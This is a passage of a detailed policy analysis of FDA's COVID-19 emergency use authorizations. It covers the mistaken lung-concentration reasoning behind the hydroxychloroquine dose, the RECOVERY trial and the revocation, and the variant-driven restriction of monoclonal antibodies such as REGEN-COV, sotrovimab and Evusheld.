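The first part of the case to fail was the claim that the dose would put enough drug in the lungs. The EUA suggested 800 mg of hydroxychloroquine on the first day and 400 mg a day after that, for four to seven days in total. FDA based this dose partly on *In Vitro Antiviral Activity and Projection of Optimized Dosing Design of Hydroxychloroquine* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2020), a study from Beijing published on March 9. The Beijing group recommended its dose less than a week after getting its laboratory result, and doctors in China began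 using the dose almost immediately, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) later recalled in *Response to Jia and Wang*.

Pharmacologists predict whether a drug will work against a virus in the body by dividing the drug's concentration at the site of infection by its EC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum effect in the laboratory. A ratio well above 1 is encouraging. Yao and colleagues measured an EC50 of 0.72 micromolar for hydroxychloroquine, estimated its concentration in the lungs with a computer model, and calculated ratios between 21 and 169. By this measure, the authorized dose looked more than sufficient.

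On May 6, FDA's antiviral division asked the agency's clinical pharmacologists to check this reasoning. In their May 15 reply, *Office of Clinical Pharmacology Consult Review*, Bergman, Fan and colleagues (2020) found that the two numbers in the ratio measured different things.

The EC50 is a concentration outside cells, because it was based on the amount of drug the laboratory added to the liquid around them. But hydroxychloroquine passes easily through cell membranes and enters acidic compartments within the cell, where it becomes electrically charged and can no longer get out. Concentrations inside cells can reach 1,000 times those outside.

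Yao and colleagues' estimate of the concentration in the lungs included this trapped drug. Their model multiplied the concentration in blood plasma, the liquid part of blood, by a lung-to-plasma ratio measured in rats, because there were no human data. The ratio was in the hundreds because the drug accumulates in lung cells. The researchers had therefore divided a concentration mostly inside cells by one outside them.

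A fair comparison uses the concentration of free drug outside the lung cells. Only free drug, meaning drug not attached to proteins, can act on the virus. It moves between the blood and the fluid around the cells, so its concentration should be about the same in both. About half of the hydroxychloroquine in plasma is free, so the corrected calculation is the plasma concentration multiplied by 0.5 and divided by the EC50, with no lung-to-plasma ratio.

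Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who included several of the same reviewers, published the calculation on May 21 in the journal article *Connecting hydroxychloroquine in vitro antiviral activity to in vivo concentration for prediction*. They took the plasma levels from a graph in the Beijing study and used the lowest level between doses. They repeated the calculation with a second laboratory's EC50 and with the EC90, the concentration that gives 90 percent of the maximum effect.

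| Calculation | Drug concentration in the lungs | Laboratory measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 15.1–121.7 µM, including drug inside cells | EC50 of 0.72 µM | 21–169 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.077–0.244 µM, free drug outside cells | EC50 of 0.72 µM | 0.11–0.34 |
| Fan and colleagues | the same | EC50 of 4.51 µM (second laboratory) | 0.017–0.054 |
| Fan and colleagues | the same | EC90 of 10 or 16.9 µM | 0.005–0.024 |

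These ranges cover several dosing schedules, including one with the same daily totals as the EUA, 800 mg and then 400 mg. On that schedule, the free drug concentration was 0.077 µM on the first day, or 0.11 times the EC50 of 0.72 µM. By the fifth day the ratio had risen to 0.20. If drug levels rise in proportion to the dose, patients would have needed roughly five to nine times as much to reach even the EC50 during those days. FDA ruled out any such increase as too toxic, chiefly because the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm.

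One objection is that viruses multiply inside cells, so the drug concentration there may be what matters. Fan and colleagues answered that the EC50 would then also have to be measured inside cells. Cells in a dish also accumulate the drug, so that EC50 would be far higher than 0.72 µM, and the ratio would still be low. This reasoning depends on lung cells in a patient accumulating the drug about as strongly as cells in a dish do. If they accumulate it much more strongly, the calculation underestimates the drug's effect.

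An animal experiment offers some support for FDA's approach. *Favipiravir at high doses has potent antiviral activity in SARS-CoV-2−infected hamsters* estimated total hydroxychloroquine in the animals' lungs at about 90 µM, well above every EC50 it found in the literature (0.7 to 17.3 µM). The drug had no effect on the infection, although it should have worked if total lung concentration were the right measure.

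The Beijing group said that critics had misread them. In *Reply to Wolowich and Kwon*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2020) wrote that they had concluded only that hydroxychloroquine was more potent than chloroquine in the laboratory. But they had also recommended a dose for patients, and many readers, including FDA, took the recommendation as a sign that the dose might work. Bergman and colleagues listed several other papers with the same mismatch and only one that had avoided it.

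The reviewers found a separate error in another group of dosing studies. To measure a drug in plasma, a laboratory spins the blood until the cells settle out. One earlier study spun its samples at only 250 times the force of gravity, but measuring hydroxychloroquine requires at least 1,000. Platelets full of the drug stayed in the plasma samples, and the measured levels were about as high as those in whole blood. Other researchers then built models from these measurements and used the models to recommend doses for COVID-19.

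FDA could have found all of this in March without a new trial. The Beijing study, which appeared 19 days before the EUA, reported the plasma levels, and pharmacologists had described decades earlier how the drug accumulates in cells. The review took nine days once the antiviral division asked for it. A review in March would have removed the main reason to think that this dose could act against the virus.

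However, the calculation could not show that the drug was useless. Hydroxychloroquine also dampens immune activity, which is why doctors prescribe it for lupus. Severe COVID-19 involves harmful inflammation, and the drug could reduce it without reaching the EC50. But Bergman and colleagues noted that this effect could also harm patients, since suppressing the immune system had proved harmful in some other viral infections. They concluded that only well-designed trials could determine whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

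### Evidence on clearing the virus

By then a randomized trial in China had tested the French finding. Tang and colleagues assigned 75 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine with standard care and 75 to standard care alone, and published their results on May 14. The treated patients took 1,200 mg a day for three days and then 800 mg a day, much more than the EUA suggested. According to FDA's memorandum, 53 of the treated patients and 56 of the others tested negative well before the trial's 28-day endpoint. The median time to a negative test was eight days with the drug and seven without it.

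Tang's trial was small and stopped early, and both doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug. Many patients had been ill for two weeks or more when they joined, so the result is weak evidence about treatment in the first days of illness. The trial still provided much better evidence than the French study, and its result conflicted with that study's.

FDA compared the French study with seven other reports on viral clearance, whose results varied widely. In one Chinese study of chloroquine, patients tested negative after a median of 3 days, compared with 9 for earlier patients who had not taken it. In another small study, patients on hydroxychloroquine took 17 days and the others took 10. Neither study was randomized. The chloroquine study also shared a flaw with the French study, because its analysis included only the 197 of 233 treated patients who had "completed" the course. FDA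 concluded that later research had not consistently reproduced the early reports. It added that nobody had established that clearing the virus faster helped patients, although in March it had considered this a reasonable assumption.

### RECOVERY

The RECOVERY trial, which the University of Oxford ran in British hospitals, settled the question for hospital patients. Its investigators started writing the protocol on March 9, 2020 and enrolled their first patient on March 19, before the US authorization. They randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments or to usual care, with twice as many in usual care as on any one drug. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

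An independent monitoring committee reviewed the accumulating results every two weeks, while the investigators could not see them. The committee had no fixed rule for stopping and had to judge when the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment nationally and globally. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) gives the members' account of how they handled hydroxychloroquine.

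On May 13 the committee had data on 1,387 patients assigned to the drug and 2,813 assigned to usual care. Slightly more patients in the hydroxychloroquine group had died and fewer had left hospital alive, but the difference in deaths could easily have been chance. The committee let the trial continue. The data could not yet rule out a modest benefit, and doctors around the world were still prescribing the drug. But continuing meant assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine who could have been assigned to the trial's other treatments, including the steroid dexamethasone, which turned out to cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

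Nine days later *The Lancet* published the since-retracted analysis of 96,000 patients, whose records supposedly came from 671 hospitals on several continents. The paper estimated that hydroxychloroquine raised the death rate by 34 percent (confidence interval 22 to 46 percent) after adjusting for other differences between patients. Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wrote to the RECOVERY investigators that they should immediately stop recruiting patients to the hydroxychloroquine group.

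The committee reviewed its own data over a holiday weekend. The MHRA asked to see the death rates in each group, but the committee refused because a leak of interim results could have damaged the trial. After discussion, the MHRA allowed recruitment to continue. The World Health Organization (WHO), however, paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international Solidarity trial, and France, Italy and Australia suspended recruitment to trials or permission to use the drug, according to Singh and Ravinetto.

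A group of 120 researchers wrote to the *Lancet* on May 28 questioning the data in the analysis it had published. On June 5, three of the four authors retracted the article because Surgisphere, the company that held the records, would not release them for an independent audit. Confidence intervals account only for chance, so the narrow interval that had made the result look very reliable did not show that the records were genuine. FDA's reviewers had assessed the article in May but left it out of the June memorandum, so the revocation did not depend on it.

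On June 4, RECOVERY's committee judged that the data had practically ruled out even a modest benefit and advised the investigators to look at the results. The next day, the investigators stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine group and announced the finding. In the preliminary figures, 25.7 percent of 1,542 patients assigned to the drug had died, compared with 23.5 percent of 3,132 assigned to usual care. The death rate was 11 percent higher with the drug, with a confidence interval from 2 percent lower to 26 percent higher.

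At best, the drug might have lowered the death rate by about 2 percent. The interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not establish that hydroxychloroquine killed patients. FDA correctly described the finding as persuasive evidence of a lack of benefit. Follow-up was complete for only about 80 percent of patients, and doctors knew who was taking the drug, but that knowledge is less likely to bias a count of deaths than a judgment about symptoms.

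The final report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that October, confirmed the result. Within 28 days, 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine (27.0 percent) and 790 of 3,155 patients in usual care (25.0 percent) had died. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days (59.6 percent against 62.9 percent).

RECOVERY used larger doses than the EUA, with 1,600 mg in the first six hours and then 400 mg every twelve hours. It is therefore a poor guide to the risks of the authorized dose, and in principle its doses could have been toxic enough to hide a benefit. ORCHID, a US trial, addressed that possibility by comparing the EUA's daily amounts with a placebo in 479 hospital patients. It stopped in June 2020 because a benefit had become very unlikely. About 10 percent of patients died in each group.

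The ORCHID trial was still recruiting when FDA revoked the EUA, and its monitors had recently recommended that it continue. FDA explained that an EUA requires a reasonable belief that the drug may work, while a trial requires only genuine uncertainty about whether it does, so revocation did not require anyone to stop research. FDA also limited its conclusion to the authorized use in hospital patients. It mentioned one trial of hydroxychloroquine for preventing illness after exposure, which had found no significant effect, but noted that the trial relied mostly on self-reported symptoms and that few participants had laboratory tests.

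### How quickly FDA responded

The RECOVERY investigators sent FDA their preliminary results on June 10, and FDA revoked the EUA five days later. FDA acted quickly after the decisive trial, but more slowly after the original case for the EUA failed. By May 15, it had the Tang trial and its own pharmacologists' review, which together removed the grounds for expecting an effect on the virus, but the EUA stayed in force for another month.

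FDA had some reason to wait. An effect on inflammation remained possible, the agency's pharmacologists had called for trials, and a large one was close to producing results. Acting in late May would also have tied the decision to the *Lancet* article.

The law did not require FDA to wait, however, and by mid-May the evidence against an antiviral effect was stronger than the evidence for one had been in March. Kesselheim and Carome were right that FDA required stronger evidence to withdraw the drug than to authorize it. FDA wrote in its June memorandum that "only randomized controlled trials can answer the question" of whether the drug helps hospital patients, but it had authorized the drug in March without such a trial.

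FDA also cited US treatment guidelines, which by June 11 advised against using the drug in hospital patients outside trials. Like the foreign guidelines in March, these were not independent evidence, since the experts who wrote them were reading the same studies.

### The missing outcome reports

Doctors' reports on how their patients fare can help FDA correct an authorization. FDA did not require such reports at first. Its March 28 letter allowed BARDA to ask for outcome reports to be made compulsory "if and when a system is established". HHS later set up an online form, and FDA's fact sheet for health professionals made prescribers responsible for filling it in. According to Pink Sheet's *Missing Data*, almost none of them did.

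By May 22 the national stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local health authorities. By May 26, BARDA had received outcomes for 1,763 patients, one of whom had taken chloroquine. The share of treated patients whose outcomes were reported is unknown, because FDA did not know how many courses had gone on to hospitals. The United States had recorded only about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases by then, most of them in people who were not hospitalized, so a large share of the tablets cannot have reached patients whom the EUA covered.

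Reports of side effects also rarely identified patients treated under the EUA. FDA's safety reviewers collected 347 reports of problems in COVID-19 patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine, and only five stated that the drug was supplied under the EUA.

The outcome reports that did arrive were of little use. Of the patients in them, 68.3 percent had left hospital and 31.7 percent had died. Their average age was 63, and doctors had rated the illness as severe or critical in 62 percent. BARDA had no comparison group, so it could not tell how many of these patients would have died without the drug. Comparing their death rate with the 23.5 percent in RECOVERY's usual-care group would repeat the French study's mistake, since the two sets of patients differed in country, severity and care. Many forms were also incomplete, and 42 percent omitted the patient's sex.

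More forms would not have solved this, because they would still have lacked a comparison group. FDA's reviewers also found 11 published studies that compared hospital patients who had taken either drug with others who had not, but concluded that the findings were inconsistent and the data too poor to judge effectiveness or safety. RECOVERY provided an answer with fewer than 5,000 patients because it had randomly assigned them to treatment groups.

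On March 25, three days before the US authorization, Britain's MHRA advised doctors to use the drug for COVID-19 only within a clinical trial. FDA also encouraged trials, but it reserved the stockpile tablets for patients outside them, so no trial would be collecting comparable data on patients treated under the EUA.

### Late disclosure of the evidence

Outsiders had little chance to check FDA's reasoning while the EUA was in force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first four COVID-19 treatment authorizations. Its report *COVID-19* (2020) found that FDA had not published details of the evidence for hydroxychloroquine until June 15, in the memorandum that ended the authorization. The internal review had become public about two weeks earlier, but only through the BuzzFeed lawsuit.

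FDA's fact sheets for doctors did not describe the evidence for hydroxychloroquine, while those for the antiviral drug remdesivir and the antibody bamlanivimab had a section on trial results that covered the patients, doses and outcomes. GAO also compared the scope of the authorizations. Hydroxychloroquine's was broader than remdesivir's, although the evidence for it was weaker. Remdesivir had been tested in a randomized, placebo-controlled trial, and FDA at first allowed it only for patients with severe disease. Hydroxychloroquine had no trial data, yet any adult hospitalized with COVID-19 could receive it if joining a trial was not possible.

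If FDA had disclosed earlier how much it relied on the Beijing dosing study, a pharmacologist outside the agency could have pointed out the flaw in April. The study was public, but FDA's reliance on it was not obvious from the authorization letter, which mentioned only limited laboratory data.

FDA officials told GAO that they favored more openness, but that federal law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information unless the company consents to their release. This limits what FDA can disclose about a new product, but it mattered less for hydroxychloroquine because the sponsor was a government agency and the studies were already in journals. GAO recommended that FDA find a way to publish its scientific reviews for every treatment and vaccine EUA, and seek new legal authority if necessary.

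FDA announced a change on November 17, 2020, the day GAO published its findings. It then published review summaries for the next two treatments it authorized and one earlier treatment, and detailed decision memoranda for the first two vaccines. GAO judged the new documents similar to what FDA releases for ordinary approvals and closed its recommendation as implemented.

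## Restricting monoclonal antibodies as variants spread

Most of the monoclonal antibodies had reduced hospitalizations in randomized trials. Unlike hydroxychloroquine, they worked when FDA authorized them, but they stopped working because the virus changed. FDA could not run a new trial each time the virus changed. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Ma, Shirk and colleagues, 2023) reported that no Omicron lineage made up most US infections for longer than 19 weeks between January 2022 and May 2023. The agency therefore relied on surveillance of the virus and on laboratory tests.

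### How FDA judged whether an antibody still worked

FDA first had to know which variants were circulating. Laboratories identify variants by sequencing, or reading the virus's genetic code, in some of the specimens that test positive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began national sequencing surveillance in November 2020. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States* (Paul, France and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,275 sequences for the two weeks ending January 2, 2021, about 0.1 percent of reported positive specimens. By late April the figure was 25,000, or 3.1 percent.

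CDC used the sequences to estimate each variant's share of infections. The specimens were not a random sample, so CDC weighted each sequence by the number of infections it represented. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median sequence became available 15 days after the patient gave the sample. CDC estimated the most recent two weeks with a model called Nowcast, which fit each variant's growth to the previous 21 weeks of data and extended the trend to the present.

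A 15-day delay matters a great deal when a variant grows quickly. Omicron's share at first doubled every 3.2 days, so its odds rose about 26-fold in that time. When sequences showed it at 1 percent, its true share could have been about 20 percent. Delta's share doubled every 7.2 days and would have grown from 1 percent to about 4 percent over the same period.

FDA also needed to know whether the antibody could stop each variant, so it asked manufacturers for neutralization tests. Eli Lilly ran many of these on artificial particles carrying a variant's spike protein instead of live virus. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for bamlanivimab 700 mg and etesevimab 1,400 IV* (2021), a memorandum on Lilly's two-antibody combination, gives the results as fold reductions in susceptibility. A 100-fold reduction means the same effect takes 100 times as much antibody.

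The combination lost almost all its activity against Beta and Gamma, with reductions of 431-fold for Beta and more than 511-fold for Gamma in some tests. It kept its activity against Delta, but one additional mutation in two Delta sublineages, AY.1 and AY.2, reduced that activity 1,235-fold. FDA therefore could not assume that closely related viruses would respond alike.

FDA acknowledged that it was unclear what small reductions meant for patients. The reduction was 5- to 11-fold for the Epsilon variant, first found in California. In Lilly's phase 3 trial, 134 participants had a virus with Epsilon's key mutation. One of the 84 who received the combination was hospitalized, compared with 3 of the 50 on placebo. The combination may well have still worked against this variant, but four hospitalizations are too few to establish that.

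Finally, FDA compared the antibody with the other available treatments. An antibody that fails in one infection out of ten is a poor choice if another treatment works in all of them, but it may be the best choice if there is no alternative. In March 2021 FDA only revised the fact sheets for the authorized antibodies, telling doctors to consider how common resistant variants were in their area.

### Why doctors could not test for the variant

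Ideally, doctors would have identified each patient's variant and chosen an antibody that worked against it. But according to FDA's memorandum, no point-of-care test, meaning one a clinic can run while the patient waits, could identify the variant. Ordinary tests detect parts of the virus that most variants share. Sequencing can distinguish variants, but under the EUAs, doctors were to treat patients as soon as possible and within 10 days of the first symptoms. The median wait for sequencing results was 15 days, so most would have come too late.

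In the winter of 2021–22, HHS made exceptions to its shipping limits for treatment sites that could distinguish variants, according to Gigafact (2022). Some laboratories could usually tell Delta from the first Omicron lineage by using a test that detects several of the virus's genes. A mutation in that Omicron lineage, which Delta lacked, made the spike gene's signal disappear. This method soon became less useful because the next major Omicron lineage, BA.2, also lacked the mutation.

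FDA's regional limits substituted for such a test, and the agency also told doctors to ask about travel. Even in a state that allowed Lilly's combination, patients were not supposed to receive it if they had recently visited an area with many resistant infections or had close contact with an infected person from one.

### Dates and delays for six antibody products

The table measures FDA's delay from the last day of the week in which resistant variants passed half of US infections. The issue and revocation dates come from FDA's archive of past EUAs. Most of the dates for the variants come from Lambrou and colleagues and Ma and colleagues.

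| Product | EUA issued | End of use nationwide | Formal revocation | Resistant variant and week it passed 50% | FDA's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab alone | Nov 9, 2020 | Apr 16, 2021 | Apr 16, 2021 | None (about 20% combined in mid-March 2021) | Acted before dominance |
| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab | Feb 9, 2021 | Jan 24, 2022, after an earlier pause | Dec 14, 2023 | Omicron, Dec 25, 2021 | 30 days |
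| REGEN-COV | Nov 21, 2020 | Jan 24, 2022 | Dec 13, 2024 | Omicron, Dec 25, 2021 | 30 days |
| Sotrovimab | May 26, 2021 | Apr 5, 2022 | Dec 13, 2024 | BA.2, Mar 26, 2022 | 10 days |
| Bebtelovimab | Feb 11, 2022 | Nov 30, 2022 | Dec 13, 2024 | BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 combined, Nov 26, 2022 (real-time estimate) | 4 days |
| Evusheld | Dec 8, 2021 | Jan 26, 2023 | Dec 13, 2024 | BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 combined, as above | About 2 months |

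FDA took only one of the six, bamlanivimab used alone, out of use by revoking its EUA. Variants likely to resist it rose from about 5 percent of sequenced viruses in mid-January 2021 to about 20 percent in mid-March, according to an FDA statement in The Rheumatologist. The government stopped distributing the drug. Lilly then asked FDA to revoke the EUA, as ContagionLive's *FDA Revokes COVID-19 Emergency Authorization for Lone Bamlanivimab* reported. The revocation caused little disruption because clinics could order etesevimab to pair with the bamlanivimab they already had.

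In the first Omicron wave, FDA acted 30 days after the resistant variant became dominant. For sotrovimab and bebtelovimab, it acted within 10 days of that point. FDA restricted sotrovimab first in the Northeast, where BA.2 was most common, on March 25, 2022, and nationwide 11 days later. Some researchers disputed whether BA.2 had made the drug ineffective in patients. FDA acted on bebtelovimab 24 days before BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 reached their combined peak of 59.3 percent.

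Evusheld's delay is the longest in the table, but its length depends on which resistant variants are counted. XBB.1.5, the variant most associated with Evusheld's withdrawal, became dominant in the week ending January 28, 2023, two days after FDA acted. But BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 also resisted Evusheld, so resistant variants had caused most infections since about late November.

### The pause and return of Lilly's combination in 2021

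In the spring of 2021, the government limited Lilly's combination by controlling its supply while leaving the EUA in force. The Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS office that distributed the antibodies, stopped shipments to a state when Beta and Gamma together exceeded 10 percent of infections there. FDA recommended that doctors in those states use other antibodies.

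Illinois, where Gamma was persistently above 20 percent, was under a shipping restriction by May 7, and Massachusetts followed, according to the Indian Health Service. By May 28 the pause covered eight states, including California and Florida (ABC News, 2021). On June 25, when the two variants made up 11.6 percent of sequenced viruses nationally, ASPR extended the pause to the whole country. Thoele (2021), in *UPDATES*, passed the notice of this extension on to treatment sites in Illinois. The notice listed REGEN-COV and sotrovimab as alternatives that probably still worked.

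The notice described Beta and Gamma as "trending upward". CDC's later estimates show that Gamma had already peaked, at 12.1 percent in the week ending June 5. Delta, which the combination could neutralize, was replacing Gamma and rose above half of infections in the week ending June 26. The national pause therefore began just as most infections were becoming treatable with the combination again.

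The pause lasted nine weeks. Delta exceeded 95 percent of infections in every region by July 31, but FDA did not restore use until August 27. By then the Delta wave had increased demand for antibodies so much that HHS soon took over deciding how many doses each state received.

When FDA restored use, it replaced the 10 percent shipping threshold with a stricter limit in the EUA itself. The combination was not authorized in any state where resistant variants exceeded 5 percent. FDA gave two reasons in its memorandum: doctors had to treat without knowing the patient's variant, and other antibodies were available that should work against all of those circulating. It would authorize use in one of the ten HHS regions under three conditions:

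- resistant variants made up no more than 5 percent of infections in the region over four weeks;
- no state in the region exceeded 5 percent;
- Nowcast predicted that the share would remain below 5 percent in the two most recent weeks.

One state above the limit could therefore keep use from resuming across its whole region. ASPR's *Distribution and Administration of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2021) lists 22 states where use could resume at once, including Illinois and Massachusetts. HHS allowed use to resume in every state on September 2, according to IHS's *Resumption in Use and Distribution of Bamlanivimab/Etesevimab in all U.S. States*. However, FDA's *Bamlanivimab and Etesevimab Authorized States, Territories, and U.S. Jurisdictions* (2021) gives October 21 as the start of authorization in all states. FDA may have removed and restored authorization in some places between those dates.

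This is the clearest case for restricting an EUA instead of revoking it. If FDA had revoked the authorization in June, Lilly would have had to reapply during the Delta wave. FDA had taken 85 days to decide on the original request, according to dates in Katayama and Shikano (2025), in *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19*.

### The Omicron wave

*SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, a CDC report from December 2021, estimated that the agency's surveillance had a 95 percent chance of detecting Omicron in mid-November if the variant caused only 0.03 percent of infections. Estimating Omicron's share of infections once it began to spread was much harder.

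On December 20, CDC announced that Omicron had caused 73 percent of new infections in the week ending December 18, up from 12.6 percent the week before, according to Michigan Public's *Omicron is now the dominant COVID strain in the U.S* (2021). Laboratory tests suggested that neither Lilly's combination nor REGEN-COV would work against it. On December 23, HHS announced in *ASPR pauses allocation of bamlanivimab and etesevimab together, etesevimab alone, and REGEN-COV* (2021) that it would stop allocating both treatments until CDC had newer data. Sotrovimab still neutralized Omicron, but only 55,000 doses were on their way, with another 300,000 due in January.

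On December 28, CDC cut its estimate of Omicron's share of U.S. cases for the week ending December 18 from 73 percent to 22.5 percent. It estimated 58.6 percent for the following week. A CDC spokesperson cited the first estimate's wide range of uncertainty and the speed of Omicron's growth, according to Fox News' *CDC significantly reduces estimate of omicron prevalence in US*.

Gigafact reported that HHS resumed distribution the next day, but only to regions where Omicron was below 80 percent. On December 31, HHS told all states that they could order both products for appropriate patients. ASPR's *Distribution and Administration of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) said that HHS had "never paused allocation" of either. That contradicts the December 23 announcement, unless the pause began and ended between two rounds of allocation.

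For the week of January 3, HHS allocated 98,992 courses of the two products, half of all the antibody courses it distributed. Yet CDC (2022) estimated that Omicron already accounted for 95.4 percent of infections in the week ending January 1. In its slides, ASPR warned that neither product would work against Omicron and advised doctors to consider them only where Delta was still common and the patient could not get or take another treatment.

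The main argument for continuing was that other treatments were scarce. The country was recording about 4.1 million cases a week, and HHS allocated 48,498 courses of sotrovimab that week, or one for every 85 cases. Most of these patients were not at high risk, but many high-risk patients would still have gone without the drug. *The clinical effectiveness of REGEN-COV in SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a study at the UHealth hospital system, noted that doctors there had no sotrovimab and could not give remdesivir to outpatients. They had not prescribed either of the new antiviral pills to any patient in the study.

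Some states acted before FDA did. Texas told doctors on December 23 to consider pausing Lilly's combination unless a laboratory result showed that the patient did not have Omicron. New Mexico recommended on January 7 that doctors stop using both products, according to NMDOH's *Update on Omicron and COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022). Omicron's estimated share there was then 60 percent, and the state expected it to reach nearly 100 percent within a week. New Mexico was receiving only 174 doses of sotrovimab a week.

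FDA restricted both products on January 24, so doctors could not use them anywhere in the country. In *FDA Limits Use of Certain Monoclonal Antibodies to Treat COVID-19*, FDA's Cavazzoni explained that Omicron caused more than 99 percent of cases and that patients should not risk side effects, such as allergic reactions, from a drug unlikely to help them. No susceptible variant returned, so FDA never lifted the restriction.

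By then the alternatives had improved. HHS (2022) allocated 52,260 courses of sotrovimab that week and almost 500,000 courses of antiviral pills, though four-fifths of the pills were molnupiravir. Eighteen days later, FDA authorized bebtelovimab, which worked against Omicron in the laboratory. Lilly's application included only one clinical study, an early-phase trial, so laboratory tests mattered in authorizing bebtelovimab as well as in removing the older antibodies.

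FDA still acted late by its own rule. The EUA for Lilly's combination had contained the 5 percent limit since August. By CDC's revised estimate, Omicron's share was far above that limit in the week ending December 18, which was 37 days before the restriction. FDA had some discretion in applying the limit, because it decided which states went on its list and had reserved the right to consider trends and the precision of the estimates. Waiting in late December was reasonable, since CDC had just cut its estimate by more than two-thirds, but by early January the remaining uncertainty was too small to justify further delay.

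### The benefit when few infections are susceptible

REGEN-COV's phase 3 trial allows an estimate of what patients stood to lose from the restriction. *Current Therapeutics for COVID-19* describes the trial, which randomly assigned high-risk outpatients to 1,200 mg, 2,400 mg or a placebo. David Weinreich and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. At 1,200 mg, the dose in use by the time of Omicron, 7 of 736 treated patients (1.0 percent) were hospitalized with COVID-19 or died, compared with 24 of 748 on placebo (3.2 percent).

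The treatment therefore prevented about 2.2 hospitalizations or deaths per 100 patients. Dividing 100 by 2.2 gives about 45 patients treated for each one prevented. If the drug works only against susceptible viruses, the number to treat is:

1 ÷ (0.022 × share of infections that are susceptible)

Applied to CDC's estimates for the winter of 2021–22, the formula gives the following results.

| Point in the Omicron wave | Susceptible share | Patients treated to prevent one hospitalization or death |
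|---|---|---|
| Before Omicron | 100% | 45 |
| Week ending Dec 18, first estimate | 27% | 170 |
| Week ending Dec 18, revised estimate | 77.5% | 59 |
| Week ending Dec 25 | 41% | 110 |
| Week ending Jan 1 | 4.6% | 990 |
| At FDA's restriction | 1% | 4,500 |

At the end of December the drug was still worth giving to a high-risk patient who could get no other treatment. Three weeks later its expected benefit was close to zero, and a serious reaction in one of every 4,500 infusions would have canceled it out. The cost of preventing one hospitalization or death also rose a hundredfold. At $2,100 a dose, the price the government paid for Lilly's combination in early 2021, it went from about $95,000 to $9.5 million, not counting the cost of giving the infusions.

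These figures are rough because the trial had only 31 events in the two groups. A simple 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.7 events prevented per 100 patients, or between 27 and 123 patients treated to prevent one event when every virus is susceptible. The benefit was larger in the 2,400 mg group, about 3.3 per 100, because the placebo patients enrolled at the same time had a higher risk.

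The calculation assumes that REGEN-COV did nothing against Omicron and kept its full effect against Delta. An Israeli study, *Effectiveness of REGEN-COV antibody combination in preventing severe COVID-19 outcomes*, partly supports the second assumption. It compared 289 treated Delta patients with 1,296 similar untreated ones and estimated that the drug cut hospitalizations by 56 percent (confidence interval 24 to 75 percent). The study was observational, and its estimate was somewhat lower than the trial's reduction of about 70 percent.

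The calculation also assumes that patients had the same risk of hospitalization or death as those in the trial, which took place before most people could be vaccinated. Vaccinated patients had less to gain, so the number needed to treat was probably higher for them. It may have been lower for Delta patients with weak immune systems, but even if their risk was five times as high, doctors would have had to treat about 900 patients to prevent one hospitalization or death when only 1 percent of infections were susceptible to the treatment.

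If a test had shown that a patient had Delta, the doctor could have expected roughly the original benefit, one hospitalization or death prevented for every 45 such patients. FDA's restriction deprived the few patients with Delta of a useful drug, but doctors could not identify them without a widely available test.

### Triggers written in advance

Evusheld was a pair of antibodies for preventing COVID-19, mainly in people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. On January 26, 2023, FDA limited its use to times when resistant variants made up no more than 90 percent of infections nationally. Resistant variants already exceeded that level, so the change took Evusheld out of use the same day, and it could return only if their share fell to 90 percent or less.

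The availability of alternatives explains much of the gap between the 5 percent limit for Lilly's combination and the 90 percent limit for Evusheld. When another antibody works equally well against every variant, each resistant infection is a reason to prefer it, and a 5 percent limit mostly allows for imprecise estimates. When there is no substitute, a drug that works in one infection out of ten may still be better than nothing if its risks are small. In its memorandum, FDA justified the 5 percent limit without estimating how many patients the limit would help or harm.

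Evusheld's rule was also national, whereas the 2021 rule was regional. This could matter when a variant spreads unevenly. XBB.1.5 became dominant in the region that includes New York four weeks before it did nationally. But a preventive antibody stays in the body for months, so the variants circulating locally on the day of the injection are a weaker guide for prevention than for treatment.

FDA applied the 90 percent rule in advance to pemivibart (Pemgarda), a preventive antibody from Invivyd. The agency authorized it in March 2024, after the Omicron descendant JN.1 had become the predominant variant by January. Pemivibart is authorized for people aged 12 or older who weigh at least 40 kg, have a moderately or severely weakened immune system, and do not have COVID-19 or a recent known exposure to it. In August 2024, while the drug was still in use, FDA limited its use to periods when resistant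 variants do not exceed 90 percent nationally.

FDA still has to use judgement when it applies a numerical trigger, because it must decide which variants count as resistant. Pemivibart's terms refer to "substantially" reduced susceptibility, and the Epsilon results show that the effect of a moderate reduction can be uncertain. The trigger also depends on continued surveillance. Ma and colleagues reported that the number of specimens sequenced each week fell from about 65,000 in January 2022 to about 4,400 in April 2023. CDC stopped publishing state estimates in May 2023, so FDA could no longer apply its 2021 rule as written, because one of the rule's three conditions requires those estimates.

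As of 2026, pemivibart is still available only under its EUA, and Invivyd is developing a successor, VYD2311, for newer variants. The EUA will lapse with the other drug EUAs on June 29, 2027. After that, patients will be able to get pemivibart only if FDA has approved it or the government has issued a new declaration.

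## Whether laboratory tests were enough to withdraw sotrovimab

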